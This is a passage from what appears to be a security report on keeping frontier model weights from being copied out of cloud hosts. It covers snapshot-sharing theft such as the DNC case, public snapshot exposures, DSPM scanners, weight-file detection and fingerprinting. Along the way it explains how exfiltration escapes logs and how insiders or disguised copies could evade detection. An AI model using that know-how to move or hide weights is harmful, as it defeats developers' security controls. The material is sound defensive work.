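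Amazon's two main competitors have different sharing rules. On Microsoft's Azure, an owner can create a shared access signature, a link that grants access to anyone who has it. MITRE lists these links as a way to pass data to an outsider. Anyone with a link to a disk snapshot can download the contents until the link expires, even without an Azure account, so an auditor who searched for outside account numbers would find none. Azure's activity log records when the link is created but not when the snapshot is downloaded. Owners can turn off this kind of export for individual disks and snapshots.

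On Google Cloud, the owner of a snapshot or image shares it with an outside user by giving that user a role on it through the ordinary access system. Google's default encryption does not prevent this access, because Google decrypts the data for anyone with permission to use it, but an owner-managed key requires a separate permission. Google always logs administrative changes but does not log most data reads by default.

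The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1537 Transfer Data to Cloud Account Mappings* lists Google's VPC Service Controls as a defence against this technique in MITRE's catalogue. The controls put a boundary around a group of projects and can block requests that cross it, even from someone with a valid password. Providers change such settings often, so a developer should ask each host to show its current settings.

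### The Democratic National Committee theft

The best-documented theft of this kind took place in September 2016, when officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, got into cloud computers belonging to the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the US Democratic Party. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Viktor Borisovich Netyksho* (2018), an indictment of 12 officers, the officers made snapshots of the computers with the cloud provider's own technology and moved them to accounts they had registered with the same provider.

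In a lawsuit over the theft, the Democratic National Committee (2018) named the provider as Amazon. Engineers used the stolen machines to test new software for analysing voter data, sometimes on small sets of real data. Staff needed a private network connection and a code sent to their phone to log in, and the committee limited which internet addresses could connect. Most of these precautions protect against unauthorised logins, but someone who already controls the cloud account can copy a machine's disk without logging in.

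On 20 September, monitoring by CrowdStrike, a security company the committee had hired after an earlier break-in, detected unauthorised access to the cloud service. Investigators looked further and found the stolen snapshots. The committee was therefore watching more closely than most organisations would, but it learned of the copying only through an investigation.

Accounts differ on how long the theft lasted. The committee says that the GRU stole snapshots between 5 and 22 September. By that account, the theft began 15 days before anyone noticed and continued for two days afterwards. In Special Counsel Robert Mueller's report on Russian interference in the election, the U.S. Department of Justice says that the GRU began making snapshots on 20 September, the day of the discovery. The public documents don't settle which account is right, and the answer affects whether faster detection would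 have helped.

Mueller's report puts the stolen data at about 300 GB and says the GRU later moved the copies from its cloud account to its own computers. A 600-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per parameter would also be about 300 GB, so the method can handle files as large as a capable model's weights.

### Whether such thefts are rare

Few other public cases involve snapshots shared with outside accounts. MITRE's entry cites the indictment as evidence that attackers have copied backups to separate accounts. It also lists three criminal groups, but none for sharing snapshots. INC Ransom and RedCurl sent files to Mega, a separate storage service, which hardly matches the entry's definition of a transfer within one service. The third, Storm-0501, used a Microsoft copying tool to send data to its own systems.

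Rapid7, a security company, saw Crimson Collective, a group active in 2025, create snapshots of disks and of a database, then export the database snapshot to a storage bucket to prepare to steal it. The 2018 theft of Imperva's test snapshot may also belong in this category.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has its own catalogue of attack techniques that it says its incident responders have observed in practice. Shannon Brazil, one of those responders, writes that the team regularly updates the catalogue from real cases and added three entries in March 2026. The catalogue has no entry for transferring data to another account, but this is only weak evidence that such thefts are rare, because it has no category for removing stolen data. A related entry, *Modify Cloud Compute Infrastructure*, describes attackers creating snapshots to take data out.

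The method is probably uncommon among ordinary criminals. Many of them find their victims' data in object storage, where they can download it directly, and those who want a ransom have little need for stealth. But some cases must go undetected. MITRE's *Establish Accounts* notes that victims mostly can't see attackers setting up their own cloud accounts, and an owner who never reviews permission changes could have a snapshot stolen without finding out. The one well-documented case is also the work of a state agency, so the small number of known cases shouldn't reassure developers much.

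### Which controls help

| Control | What it stops | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation-wide policy against outside sharing | Sharing by anyone in the covered accounts, including their administrators | Exceptions for recovery, migration and support | People who can change the policy; direct reading with stolen credentials |
| Keys restricted to named accounts | Use of an encrypted snapshot by any other account | Upkeep, and failed recoveries if someone makes a mistake | Unencrypted copies; people who can change the key's permissions or copy the data under another key |
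| Separate accounts for weights | Access by most staff, and by thieves who take over their accounts | More accounts to manage and slower work for engineers | Administrators of those accounts; stray copies elsewhere |
| Alerts on permission changes | Nothing directly, but staff can respond sooner | Time spent on false alarms | Direct reading without sharing; copies finished before anyone responds |

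The organisation-wide policy is the best place to start. Unit 42 says it can block an action even when a thief has administrator credentials, which the other three controls can't reliably do. AWS advises customers to test these policies in a development environment first, since a badly written one can stop legitimate work. The host can allow sharing with its recovery account and block all other sharing. The policy should also restrict direct reading to the backup software that needs it, or a thief could read the data without sharing anything.

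Keeping weights in a separate account makes the other controls work better. People may share snapshots from a busy engineering account every week for ordinary reasons, but an account that holds only weights might have one approved destination, so sharing a snapshot anywhere else is suspicious. The separation fails if engineers convert or test the weights in their usual account, where looser rules apply to snapshots of the build disk.

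**Alerts** are easy to set up but need tuning. Elastic's *AWS EC2 EBS Snapshot Shared or Made Public* (2024), a ready-made rule from a maker of search and security software, reports successful additions to a snapshot's permissions. Elastic rates these as medium severity and warns that backup software may share snapshots routinely. A host that shares daily snapshots of 50 disks with a recovery account could receive 18,250 alerts a year. It could exclude the recovery account from the rule, but would then get no warning if a thief took it over.

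If the sharing was unauthorised, Elastic recommends removing the permission at once, checking whether the outside account made a copy, and contacting Amazon if the evidence suggests it did. Removing the permission doesn't delete an existing copy, so an alert is useful mainly if someone reads it within minutes.

All four controls are weakest against an insider at the host. If the weights are in the host's account, the host's administrators write the policy, manage the keys and receive the alerts. An administrator could add an exception for an outside account, share a snapshot and remove the exception within hours. The log would record each change, but the developer would see the log only if the host shared it.

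The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1537 Transfer Data to Cloud Account* lists an authorisation control that both the cloud provider and its customer have to apply. A developer can ask its host for something similar. Any change to the sharing policy or to a key's permissions should need approval from two people. The host should also send its management log, as entries are written, to an account that the developer controls, so that an insider can't delete the developer's copy. The developer's staff can then check the log for permission changes that nobody told them about.

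These measures don't help much when the host is also the cloud provider, as Amazon is for Bedrock. Some of the provider's employees maintain the systems that enforce the policies and write the logs, and they might be able to copy a disk without using the sharing feature. The developer can protect a recovery copy from them by encrypting it before delivery, but this doesn't protect a snapshot of a serving machine's disk, which is another reason to leave those disks out of the snapshot schedule.

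## Snapshots, images and storage left open to the public

The owner of a snapshot on Amazon's cloud can share it with named accounts or with everyone. A thief can access a public snapshot without stealing a key. Some owners publish snapshots and machine images on purpose, for instance to distribute free software. Others do it by mistake or to save time. VentureBeat quotes Ofer Maor of the security company Mitiga as saying that some users share a snapshot publicly for a few minutes so that a colleague can fetch it, and may then forget about it.

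Amazon lets any customer list all the public snapshots and machine images in a region, which makes them much easier to find than open storage buckets, whose names an outsider has to guess. Several researchers have used these lists to estimate how much private data is open to anyone.

### From counting snapshots to opening them

In an early count, published in May 2018 as *Beyond S3*, Scott Piper of the security company Duo found 116,386 public disk snapshots from 3,213 accounts, 373 public database snapshots from 227 accounts, and 711,598 public machine images from 20,952 accounts. Piper did not try to judge which owners had meant to publish. Ubuntu, which distributes a free operating system, owned 46% of the disk snapshots, and those were clearly intentional. Of the accounts with public disk snapshots, 79% had just one. These made up only about 2% of the total, but a single public snapshot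 looks more like a mistake than 50,000 of them do.

TechCrunch reported in 2019 that Ben Morris of Bishop Fox, a security-testing company, had built a tool that copied public disk snapshots and listed their contents. The work took two months and cost a few hundred dollars. Morris found passwords, keys and source code from healthcare providers, technology companies and a contractor that stored data for US federal agencies, but did not try any of the passwords or keys.

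According to ramimac.me's *Publicly Exposed AWS Document DB Snapshots* (2024), Morris confirmed 50 exposures in one region and estimated that there could be as many as 1,250 across all regions. That would be about 1% of the snapshots Duo had counted a year earlier. The estimate is rough because regions differ in size and customers.

Bishop Fox's *Dufflebag* also reports that some of the secrets came from machines reachable only from inside a company's network. A host that cuts its build machine off from the internet could therefore still expose the weights on it by publishing a snapshot of its disk.

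In January 2021 the researcher Dolev Farhi reported finding various passwords and keys in a study of 60,000 public machine images. The study covered one region and selected images by keyword, so its results can't be extrapolated to all of Amazon's cloud.

### How long exposures last

Mitiga studied public database snapshots from 21 September to 20 October 2022. Its software checked every region once an hour, copied the snapshots it found and extracted their contents. Few developers would store weights in a database, but the study is useful because it measured how long each snapshot stayed public. Dark Reading's *Thousands of Amazon RDS Snapshots Are Leaking Corporate PII* reports that Mitiga saw 2,783 snapshots, of which 810 were public for the whole month and 1,859 for one or two days.

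Mitiga looked more closely at about 650 snapshots, leaving out those whose names suggested a test and those from accounts that published many. One held a car-rental company's customer records and was public all month. Another was public for less than four hours and held private messages and password data from a dating app with about 2,200 users. Mitiga did not say how many snapshots contained private data.

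A short exposure can give a thief enough time to copy the data. Morris told TechCrunch that the Bishop Fox tool would copy a disk exposed for "even just a couple of minutes". Amazon emails customers who make a database snapshot public, but in Mitiga's test the email took 23 minutes to arrive.

### The 2024 studies

The largest study of machine images is Security Cafe's *AWS CloudQuarry* (2024), by Eduard Agavriloae and Matei Josephs. In December 2023 they listed 3.17 million public images in 27 regions, then excluded those they thought unlikely to contain secrets.

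| Step | Images left |
|---|---|
| All public images | 3.17 million |
| Without images from Amazon's marketplace | About 1.5 million |
| Without Amazon's own images and a few thousand they couldn't open | Just under 1 million |
| Without accounts that had more than 50 public images | 27,858 |
| Without images that had more than three disks or any disk over 200 GB | 26,778 |

Agavriloae and Josephs started a machine from each remaining image and searched its disks for keys, passwords and code. They found 121 distinct Amazon access keys that still worked, about 20 of which gave full control of an account. Their cloud bill was a little over $500.

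The two researchers wrote to more than 70 companies that owned the keys and got about five replies. After 90 days, all but ten of the keys still worked. The researchers then gave the list to Amazon, which notified the customers. Two weeks later, 58 keys still worked.

Later that month Rami McCarthy, who runs ramimac.me, published a smaller study of snapshots from DocumentDB, one of Amazon's database services. McCarthy searched 28 regions and found 52 public snapshots in six of them. Thirty had names that suggested a test or an example. Only one of the other 22 contained any data, a 3.5 TB database from the cinema chain Cinemark's Brazilian business, with 8.4 million user records and 10.8 million payment records. An error in Amazon's documentation had been leading customers to publish these snapshots, and Amazon has since corrected it.

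### Secrets in public container images

*Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk* (Morag, 2025) reports more recent research by Flare, a company that sells monitoring for leaked data. Flare studied Docker Hub, a widely used public registry for container images. Techzine reports that a scan in November 2025 found 10,456 images with exposed keys, and that Flare traced the more serious cases to 101 companies. Almost 4,000 of the keys were for AI services.

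Many of the leaks came from employees' or contractors' personal registry accounts, which the employer's monitoring didn't cover. Developers often deleted a leaked key from the image, but Morag found that 75% didn't revoke it, so anyone who had already copied it could still use it.

The publishers of these images usually meant them to be public and overlooked what was inside. A host that releases its serving software as a public image could make the same mistake if the build process packed model weights into the image. Checking the image's permissions wouldn't reveal the problem, because the host intended the image to be public.

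### Why the totals mislead

| Study | Public items counted | Confirmed exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Duo, 2018 | 116,386 disk snapshots | Did not check |
| Morris, 2019 | No exact total | 50 in one region |
| Farhi, 2021 | 60,000 machine images analysed | Various secrets, no total |
| Mitiga, 2022 | 2,783 database snapshots in a month | Several with personal data, no total |
| Security Cafe, 2024 | 3.17 million machine images | 121 working Amazon keys |
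| ramimac.me, 2024 | 52 DocumentDB snapshots | 1 |
| Flare, 2025 | 10,456 container images with exposed keys | 101 companies identified |

The first column of numbers mostly counts what people published on purpose. Millions of machine images are public, but far fewer companies made one public by mistake.

The confirmed figures are probably too low. Agavriloae and Josephs excluded accounts with more than 50 public images because they assumed these belonged to software vendors. A company that accidentally published a daily image of its build machine would have passed that limit in less than two months. Their main measure was also working keys, so an image full of private files but without a valid key would not have added to the 121.

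### Microsoft's 38 TB

In the best-documented exposure by an AI research team, Microsoft researchers published code and models for image recognition on GitHub, with a link for downloading the model files from Azure. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* explains that the link gave access to the entire storage account, which held another 38 TB of private data. This included backups of two employees' workstations, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. Anyone with the link could also delete or replace files, including the models offered for download.

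| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 July 2020 | A link appears on GitHub, set to expire on 5 October 2021 |
| 6 October 2021 | Someone extends the expiry date to 2051 |
| 22 June 2023 | Wiz, a cloud-security company, finds the exposure and reports it |
| 24 June 2023 | Microsoft cancels the link |
| 18 September 2023 | Both companies publish accounts |

The private data was therefore open for more than 20 months, and for almost three years if the link gave the same access from the start. The link was due to expire in 2021, but someone renewed it for another 30 years.

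Microsoft (2023) disclosed that its own scanner had found the link earlier, but that the company had wrongly dismissed the finding as a false alarm. It said no customer data was exposed. It did not say whether it could tell from its logs who had used the link before Wiz did.

They may not have been able to. Unlike with a link to a disk snapshot, Azure has no record of this kind of link being created, because the user's browser signs it without contacting Azure. Azure logs each use of the link only if the owner has turned on logging for that storage account, at extra cost. By default it keeps only summary figures, for up to 93 days. In June 2023 those would have gone back only to about late March, missing the two and a half years before that.

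This case applies more directly to weights than the database leaks do, because AI developers regularly publish some models and keep others secret, and a researcher could easily store both in one account. An auditor who relied on the account's settings would also have missed the exposure, since they showed the account as private. Wiz recommends a separate storage account for anything shared with outsiders, so that an overly broad link exposes only files meant to be public. Microsoft advises setting links to expire within an hour.

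### The Ernst & Young backup

In 2025 the security company Neo Security found a 4 TB database backup on Azure that anyone could download. Paganini (2025), in *EY Exposes 4TB SQL Server Backup Publicly on Microsoft Azure*, describes how Neo Security's researcher asked the server for the file's size and then downloaded only the first 1,000 bytes, enough to confirm that the backup was unencrypted. Merger documents and internet domain records linked the file to a company that the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) acquired in 2020.

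The researcher needed 15 attempts to reach EY's security team. Neo Security praised the team's response, but the fix took a week. EY told TechRadar (*EY reportedly leaked a massive 4TB database online*) that the problem was limited to an entity acquired by EY Italy, separate from its global systems, and that "No client information, personal data, or confidential EY data has been impacted."

Neo Security didn't read the contents and didn't know how long the file had been open, so its warning that several criminals had probably taken it is a guess. EY's assurance is also hard to assess, because EY didn't say in its statement what was in the backup or whether logs showed any downloads.

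The file was large enough to hold several copies of a frontier model. At one gigabit per second, a stranger could have downloaded it in about nine hours. A host that buys another company also takes over its cloud accounts, and should search them before moving any weights there.

### Whether anyone has found exposed model weights

None of these studies reports finding a frontier developer's weights. The closest case involves models that were probably much smaller. In *Silent Sabotage*, Oliveira and Fiser describe an internet scan that found 8,817 container registries that were supposed to be private but required no login. They examined 3,579 registries, whose images contained 1,453 different AI models. Some of the models came from companies that sell face recognition and traffic monitoring to cities. Trend Micro, the security company behind the study, reported that the number of exposed registries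 had doubled since 2023.

At least some of these models were probably proprietary, which would mean companies have already left secret weights open to anyone. Oliveira and Fiser don't say how many were proprietary, and some of the files may have been copies of models that anyone can download.

The other studies report no frontier case, but this is weak evidence that none has happened, because the researchers were mostly looking for something else. Security Cafe skipped disks over 200 GB and collected only files smaller than 25 MB, and either limit would have excluded a 1 TB model. A model with 300 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, takes up 150 GB and could have been on one of the disks it searched. Its researchers saved a list of nearly every file name, so such a model might appear there.

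### What providers now block

Amazon has made it harder to publish machine images by accident. Datadog's *Publicly shared AMI* says that in October 2023 the company announced a default block on public images for all new accounts and for existing accounts with no public images. The default left out accounts that already had a public image, although these were the most likely to have a problem. Turning the block on later doesn't make images private if they are already public. To publish an image from a blocked account, the owner must turn the block off, wait about ten minutes and type a confirmation.

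Amazon also offers a setting that blocks public sharing of disk snapshots, but Datadog's *Publicly shared EBS snapshot* explains that the owner has to turn it on separately in each region. A host that expands into a new region to get more processors could forget to turn it on there. Mitiga confirmed that encrypting a database snapshot with a key from Amazon's key service also prevents customers from making it public.

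It is unclear how much these measures have reduced exposures. Agavriloae and Josephs made their list only two months after the new default for images. Flare's 2025 figures come from Docker Hub, where Amazon's settings have no effect.

### Checking for public copies

An owner has to check each account and region separately. Each region has three lists to check, for disk snapshots, database snapshots and machine images, so an account has 84 across the 28 regions McCarthy searched. A host with 50 accounts would have 4,200 lists and would need software to check them.

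| Where weights may be | What to check | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Disk snapshots | Whether the permissions include everyone | Regions the host no longer uses |
| Machine images | Whether anyone may start a machine from the image | The image can be public while its snapshot is marked private |
| Object storage | Whether files or buckets are open, and which links exist | A link can open an account that looks private |
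| Container registries | Whether downloading requires a login | Personal accounts of employees and contractors |

Old machine images need particular care. Amazon marks an image as deprecated after two years, which removes it from the web console's listings, but people can still find it with other tools and start machines from it.

Bishop Fox also recommends searching Amazon's public lists for the organisation's own name, because some exposed snapshots may be in accounts its security team does not know about. A developer could also search for the names of its hosts and unreleased models.

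Occasional checks miss most short exposures. If a snapshot is public for two days, a monthly check has about a 7% chance of catching it, and two-thirds of the snapshots in Mitiga's study were public for only a day or two. Blocking public sharing is therefore more important than searching frequently. For accounts that need an exception to the block, alerts on permission changes can flag new exposures.

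A host should also be easy to warn. McCarthy's emails to Cinemark bounced, and the company fixed the problem only after McCarthy published the findings, eight days after the first attempt to contact it. Publishing a security address and having someone read it every day would have taken little effort.

### After a past exposure

If an unencrypted snapshot was ever public, Bishop Fox advises its owner to assume that everything on it is now public knowledge. The owner should make the snapshot private, work out what it contained, replace every exposed key and find out why someone published it.

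Logs can rarely rule out that an outsider took a copy, though they sometimes prove it. Amazon confirmed to Mitiga in 2022 that it did not log the copying of public database snapshots. An outsider's direct reads of a disk snapshot don't appear in the owner's log either.

After making the snapshot private, the host should keep it as evidence. Investigators can then recreate the disk on an isolated machine and see which files were exposed. If the disk held a key to the storage that holds the primary copy of the weights, the host also needs to check who has used that key and what they read.

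If investigators find a complete, readable set of weights, the host should tell the developer immediately, and the developer should plan as if someone else has the model, even if the exposure was short. If the weights were encrypted, the investigators need to find out whether the key was also exposed. If the disk held only one part of a split model, they need to find out where the other parts were stored and whether those were public too.

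## Scanning storage for weight files nobody has listed

A host can check a snapshot's settings to see whether it is public, but it has to read the data to see whether the snapshot contains weights. Data security posture management (DSPM) software searches whole cloud accounts for personal and financial data. It can find storage that a company has forgotten, but its standard rules don't recognise weights.

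### How DSPM software works

The software first asks the cloud provider's management interface for a list of the buckets, databases and disks in every account the customer has connected. It then reads part of what it finds. Microsoft's *About data security posture management* says the company's product picks out storage areas that might hold sensitive data and reads up to 20 MB of each file there. Netskope, another vendor, lets customers choose what percentage of the files in a bucket each scan covers. At 10%, a scan would have a 90% chance of skipping a model saved as a single file.

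Next, the software compares the samples with a set of rules and labels each store by the kind of data in it. It also works out who can read the store and whether it can be reached from the internet. Finally, it ranks the findings. Microsoft's product gives priority to "attack paths", such as a machine that is open to the internet and can read a sensitive store. Because the ranking depends on the labels, a bucket containing a frontier model could rank last if its contents matched none of the rules for sensitive data.

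Scans also take time to detect changes. Microsoft's *Support and prerequisites for data security posture management* says first results arrive within 24 hours, but the software can take up to eight days to detect changes to files in a store it has already discovered. An engineer could copy weights to a test bucket on Monday and delete them on Friday without any scan detecting them.

### Scanning a disk makes another copy

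Scanners usually read a machine's disk from a snapshot so the machine can keep working. The scan therefore creates another copy of any weights on the disk, which lasts for a few minutes or hours. Different products store this copy in different places.

| Scanner | Where the temporary copy goes | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's machine scanner | An isolated environment in the same region | Microsoft deletes it after collecting the results, typically within minutes |
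| Microsoft's scanner for Amazon databases | An environment that Microsoft owns, in the same region | Microsoft destroys it after the scan |
| Datadog's vulnerability scanner | The customer's own cloud account | The scanner deletes it |
| Amazon Inspector | The customer's own cloud account, with a label | Amazon deletes it |
| Orca Security | Orca shares the snapshot with its own account and makes a disk from it there | Orca deletes the snapshots it created |

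Orca's method uses the same sharing feature as the theft from the Democratic National Committee, so a policy against outside sharing would block the method unless the host made an exception. AWS's *How Orca Security efficiently shares encrypted Amazon EBS Snapshots* explains that Orca also couldn't open snapshots encrypted with Amazon's default key, so it had to copy all the data under another key for every scan. The two companies' solution was for customers to change their default key.

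The scanner's permissions are also a risk. According to Microsoft's list of required permissions, its machine scanner on Amazon's cloud can copy any snapshot in the account and change who may use it, though it can delete only snapshots with its own label. An intruder who took over the scanner's role could share a snapshot of the build disk with an outside account.

A scanner that works entirely inside the host's account is the better choice for weights. AWS says Inspector labels the snapshots it makes, so a host can search for that label to find any that a failed scan left behind.

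### Why rules for personal data miss weights

Fortinet's *DSPM* gives a typical list of what these products look for: credit card and bank account numbers, social security numbers, email addresses, phone numbers and dates of birth. All of these have a recognisable form. A card number, for example, has a fixed length and a final digit that the software can check against the others. A single weight is just a number, such as 0.0173, with no pattern to distinguish it from a number in a weather forecast.

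Many scanning products never open weight files. Microsoft's list of supported file types covers office documents, text and a few data formats, but no weight formats. Google Cloud's *Supported file types and scanning modes* lists the common weight formats in a group called "AI Models", but marks the group "Not scanned at this time". Google's software also skips files it doesn't recognise.

Google Cloud's *Overview of sensitive data discovery* says the software sorts the files in each bucket into groups, including one for AI models, so an auditor could use it to look for buckets that contain them. But it sorts files by their extension. Engineers often save PyTorch weights as ".bin" files, which Google puts in the group for executable programs.

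Amazon's scanner, Macie, skips files in formats it can't analyse but reports how many each bucket contains and their total size, according to AWS's *Supported storage classes and formats*. A terabyte of "unclassifiable" files in a bucket meant for text logs is worth checking for weights. However, Macie analyses only the latest version of each file, so it would miss overwritten weights that the bucket still keeps as an older version.

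### Recognising a weight file

A scanner can start with file sizes and names, which a storage listing shows without anyone opening the files, but neither is reliable. Database backups and disk images are also large, and engineers often split a model into hundreds of files of a few gigabytes each. File names can be very informative, though anyone can change them. ggml's *gguf.md*, the specification of the GGUF format, recommends names that give the model, its number of parameters, its version, its precision and the part number, such as "00003-of-00009".

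A file's internal structure is much harder to change by accident. Weight files consist of tensors, which are blocks of numbers such as the matrix for one layer of the model. In most formats, the file starts with a header that describes the tensors.

| Format | How the file starts | What to check next | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | An 8-byte number giving the header's length, then the character "{" | Whether the tensors listed in the header account for the whole file | Almost nothing |
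| GGUF | The letters "GGUF" | The version and the number of tensors | GGUF files that contain only a vocabulary or a small add-on to a model |
| PyTorch | Usually the marker of a ZIP archive | Whether the archive contains a "pickle" file and blocks of raw numbers | Ordinary ZIP archives and modern office documents |

Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* limits the header to 100 MB and requires the tensors to fill the rest of the file without gaps, so a scan can test for the format very strictly. If the first eight bytes give a header length of 50,000 bytes and the last tensor ends 4,000,000,000 bytes after the header, the file must be exactly 4,000,050,008 bytes long. A file of another kind would be extremely unlikely to pass.

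The test also requires reading only a tiny fraction of each large file. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* shows how a program can fetch the first eight bytes and then the header, without downloading the rest. A host could check 100,000 large files this way.

According to AIROM, an open-source tool for listing AI components, PyTorch files are pickle files in a ZIP archive. Wiz warns that a pickle file can run hidden code when a program loads it, so a scanner should list what is in the archive without loading the model. Older PyTorch files aren't ZIP archives, so they need a separate test.

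A scan for file headers can miss some copies. Encryption or compression hides the header, a memory snapshot may never have had one, and if someone cuts a file into pieces, only the first piece keeps it.

### Matching a file to a particular model

A large host may store thousands of public models, so after listing every weight file, the auditor still needs to know which ones belong to the developer.

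The simplest method is to compare hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Even a tiny change to the file changes its hash. RAND recommends hashing weights to detect tampering, and a developer can use the same hashes to recognise copies. A scanning program can hash a whole file, fixed-size blocks of it, or each tensor separately. It can also compare the tensors' names and shapes and ignore the numbers in them. The most elaborate method is to compare statistical fingerprints, which are based on properties of the numbers that tend to persist when someone modifies the model.

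| Method | Renamed file | Split file | Converted format | Lower precision | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-file hash | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Block hash | Works | Mostly works | Usually fails | Fails | Finds only unchanged blocks |
| Tensor hash | Works | Works if no tensor is cut in two | Works if the numbers keep their order and precision | Fails | Finds only unchanged tensors |
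| Tensor names and shapes | Works | Finds the tensors in each part | Shapes often match, names may not | Mostly works | Works |
| Statistical fingerprint | Works | Works once the needed tensors are together | Works if the scanner can read the new format | Usually works | Usually works |

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a model to a task. If it changes every weight, no hash will match. But engineers often train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged, in which case tensor hashes would still find them.

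Converting a model to GGUF can change its tensor hashes, even at full precision, because the GGUF specification allows the conversion program to rearrange the numbers to make the model run faster. The specification also recommends its own names for tensors. An auditor can prepare by converting the model to each format that the host's engineers use and hashing the results.

Tensor names and shapes are good for a first pass but can't confirm a match. Two versions of one model often have identical shapes, and a file of random weights that engineers made for load tests often has the same shapes as the real model. Hashing one large tensor and comparing the result with the hash of the same tensor in the known model would settle whether the file contains the real weights.

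### Statistical fingerprints

Researchers developed these fingerprints mainly to show that one public model derives from another. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one matrix from each layer, the one that controls how much of the layer's intermediate results pass through. The method calculates the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions, and reduces them to one number that is low if a few directions dominate. Averaging these numbers across neighbouring layers gives eight numbers for the whole model. The similarity between two models, from 0 to 1, is the square of the correlation between their eight numbers.

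Fine-tuned models and other close relatives scored at least 0.97 against the models they were compared with. Reducing the precision gave 0.93 at 4 bits and 0.91 at 8 bits, and removing six of a model's 32 layers gave 0.92. Unrelated models scored at most 0.23. The gap is wide, but it comes from only 29 pairs of models. Unrelated models could also match by chance, because each comparison uses only eight numbers. If those numbers were independent draws from a normal distribution, about 3 in 10,000 pairs of unrelated models would score above 0.9.

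*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) presents MDIR, a method that starts with the table each model uses to turn tokens into lists of numbers. MDIR finds the rotation that best lines up one model's table with the other's. Between related models, this is usually close to no rotation or a simple reordering, while between unrelated models it looks random. MDIR then estimates how likely such a good match would be by chance. It needs only one pair of matrices at a time and doesn't run either model.

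Zhang and Goldstein compared MDIR with four older methods on a public benchmark. The last column shows how many related models each method found when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of unrelated models as related.

| Method | Overall accuracy | Related models found at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 81.2% | 37.4% |
| REEF | 89.2% | 63.4% |
| HuRef | 99.2% | 94.3% |
| PDF | 99.6% | 99.2% |
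| MDIR | 100% | 100% |

These rates depend heavily on how someone has changed the model. HuRef did well here, but *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that after pruning, which removes parts of a model, one of HuRef's two measures showed almost no similarity and the other stayed below 0.58. *SELF* (2025) reports that both measures missed some fine-tuned versions of Llama 2. MDIR could therefore miss copies at a host despite its perfect score on one benchmark.

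Even at a 1% false-alarm rate, a host with 5,000 unrelated public models would get about 50 false matches for each secret model, though staff could rule out most of them quickly by checking where the files came from.

Someone can also disguise a copy. *FNF* (2026) explains that reordering and rescaling a model's weights can defeat direct comparison without changing the model's answers. MDIR can detect copies altered this way, but Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that other combinations of changes might escape it. This matters if the auditor suspects an insider, but not for forgotten copies, which nobody has tried to disguise.

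Most of the published tests use public models with around 7 billion parameters. The method from He and colleagues also assumes that each layer has one matrix of the right kind, but many large models have a separate one for each expert. A developer should test any fingerprint on its own models, including the converted and lower-precision versions that its hosts use, before relying on it.

### Checking a disk by random sampling

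Reading every byte of a large host's storage could take weeks, but a small random sample of each disk is enough to find exact copies. On Amazon's cloud, the auditor can read a snapshot directly in blocks of 512 KiB.

Suppose a 10 TB disk contains a 1 TB model. A randomly chosen block has a 10% chance of belonging to the model and a 90% chance of missing it. The chance that every check misses is:

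chance of missing the model = (1 − size of model ÷ size of disk)ⁿ

where n is the number of blocks checked. With 44 checks, this is 0.9⁴⁴, or just under 1%. To find how many checks keep the chance of a miss at 1% or less, the auditor divides the logarithm of 0.01 by the logarithm of the chance that one check misses, and rounds up.

| What is on the disk | Share of the disk | Checks needed | Data read |
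|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB model on a 10 TB disk | 10% | 44 | 23 MB |
| 1 TB model on a 100 TB disk | 1% | 459 | 241 MB |
| One 125 GB part of a model on a 10 TB disk | 1.25% | 367 | 192 MB |
| 1 TB model in 1,000 TB of storage | 0.1% | 4,603 | 2.4 GB |

Making 44 checks on each of 2,000 10 TB disks would mean reading about 46 GB instead of 20 million GB. A partly empty disk needs fewer checks. AWS's *Concepts for EBS direct APIs* describes a way to list the blocks that a snapshot contains, and if a 10 TB disk holds only 3 TB of data, 12 checks are enough. Sampling can also find the remains of a deleted model, which a list of files would not show.

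The formula works only if several conditions hold:

- **The blocks must line up.** If someone recreated the disk from a snapshot, every block is where it was before. But if someone copied the file to another disk, it probably starts partway through a block, and hashes of whole 512 KiB blocks won't match. Most file systems start files at multiples of 4 KiB, so the auditor can instead divide each block into 128 pieces of 4 KiB and hash those. The developer's list for a 1 TB model would then have about 244 million hashes and take up nearly 8 GB.
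- **The data must be readable and unchanged.** Encryption inside the disk, compression, lower precision and full fine-tuning all produce different bytes. Conversion usually shifts the data as well. A slower program can look for known pieces at every possible position, but only if the numbers themselves are the same.
- **The checks must be random and independent.** Reading 44 blocks in a row tells the auditor little more than reading one, because a large file tends to occupy long stretches of a disk.
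- **The known blocks must be distinctive.** The developer should leave out blocks of zeros and anything that also appears in a public model.

A 1% chance of a miss applies to each disk separately, so if five disks held the model, the chance of missing at least one would be about 5%. Doubling the checks to 88 would reduce the chance of a miss on each disk to about 1 in 10,000.

Scanning a series of snapshots of the same disk takes less work than scanning separate disks, because Amazon can list the blocks that differ between two of the snapshots. In a test, Unit 42 researchers hid a file of passwords on a disk and found it in nine seconds by comparing two snapshots. Reading every changed block would have meant reading only 34 MB. For the build disk in the earlier illustrative count, an auditor could check the first of the 14 snapshots and then only the 5 GB that changed each day.

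### What current products claim to find

Several vendors now say they can find AI models. Wiz says its product detects models in formats such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, on virtual machines and in storage buckets. Palo Alto Networks' *Why Self-Managed AI Models Are Blind Spots* (2025) describes continuous scanning for models a company runs itself and for ones it no longer uses. ZeroPath says it identifies weights by their file signature, so renaming a file doesn't hide it, but its product searches code projects rather than a company's whole storage. Alibaba Cloud offers to detect AI components on servers, snapshots and images, but these seem to be software more than weights, since its description mentions component names, versions and package paths.

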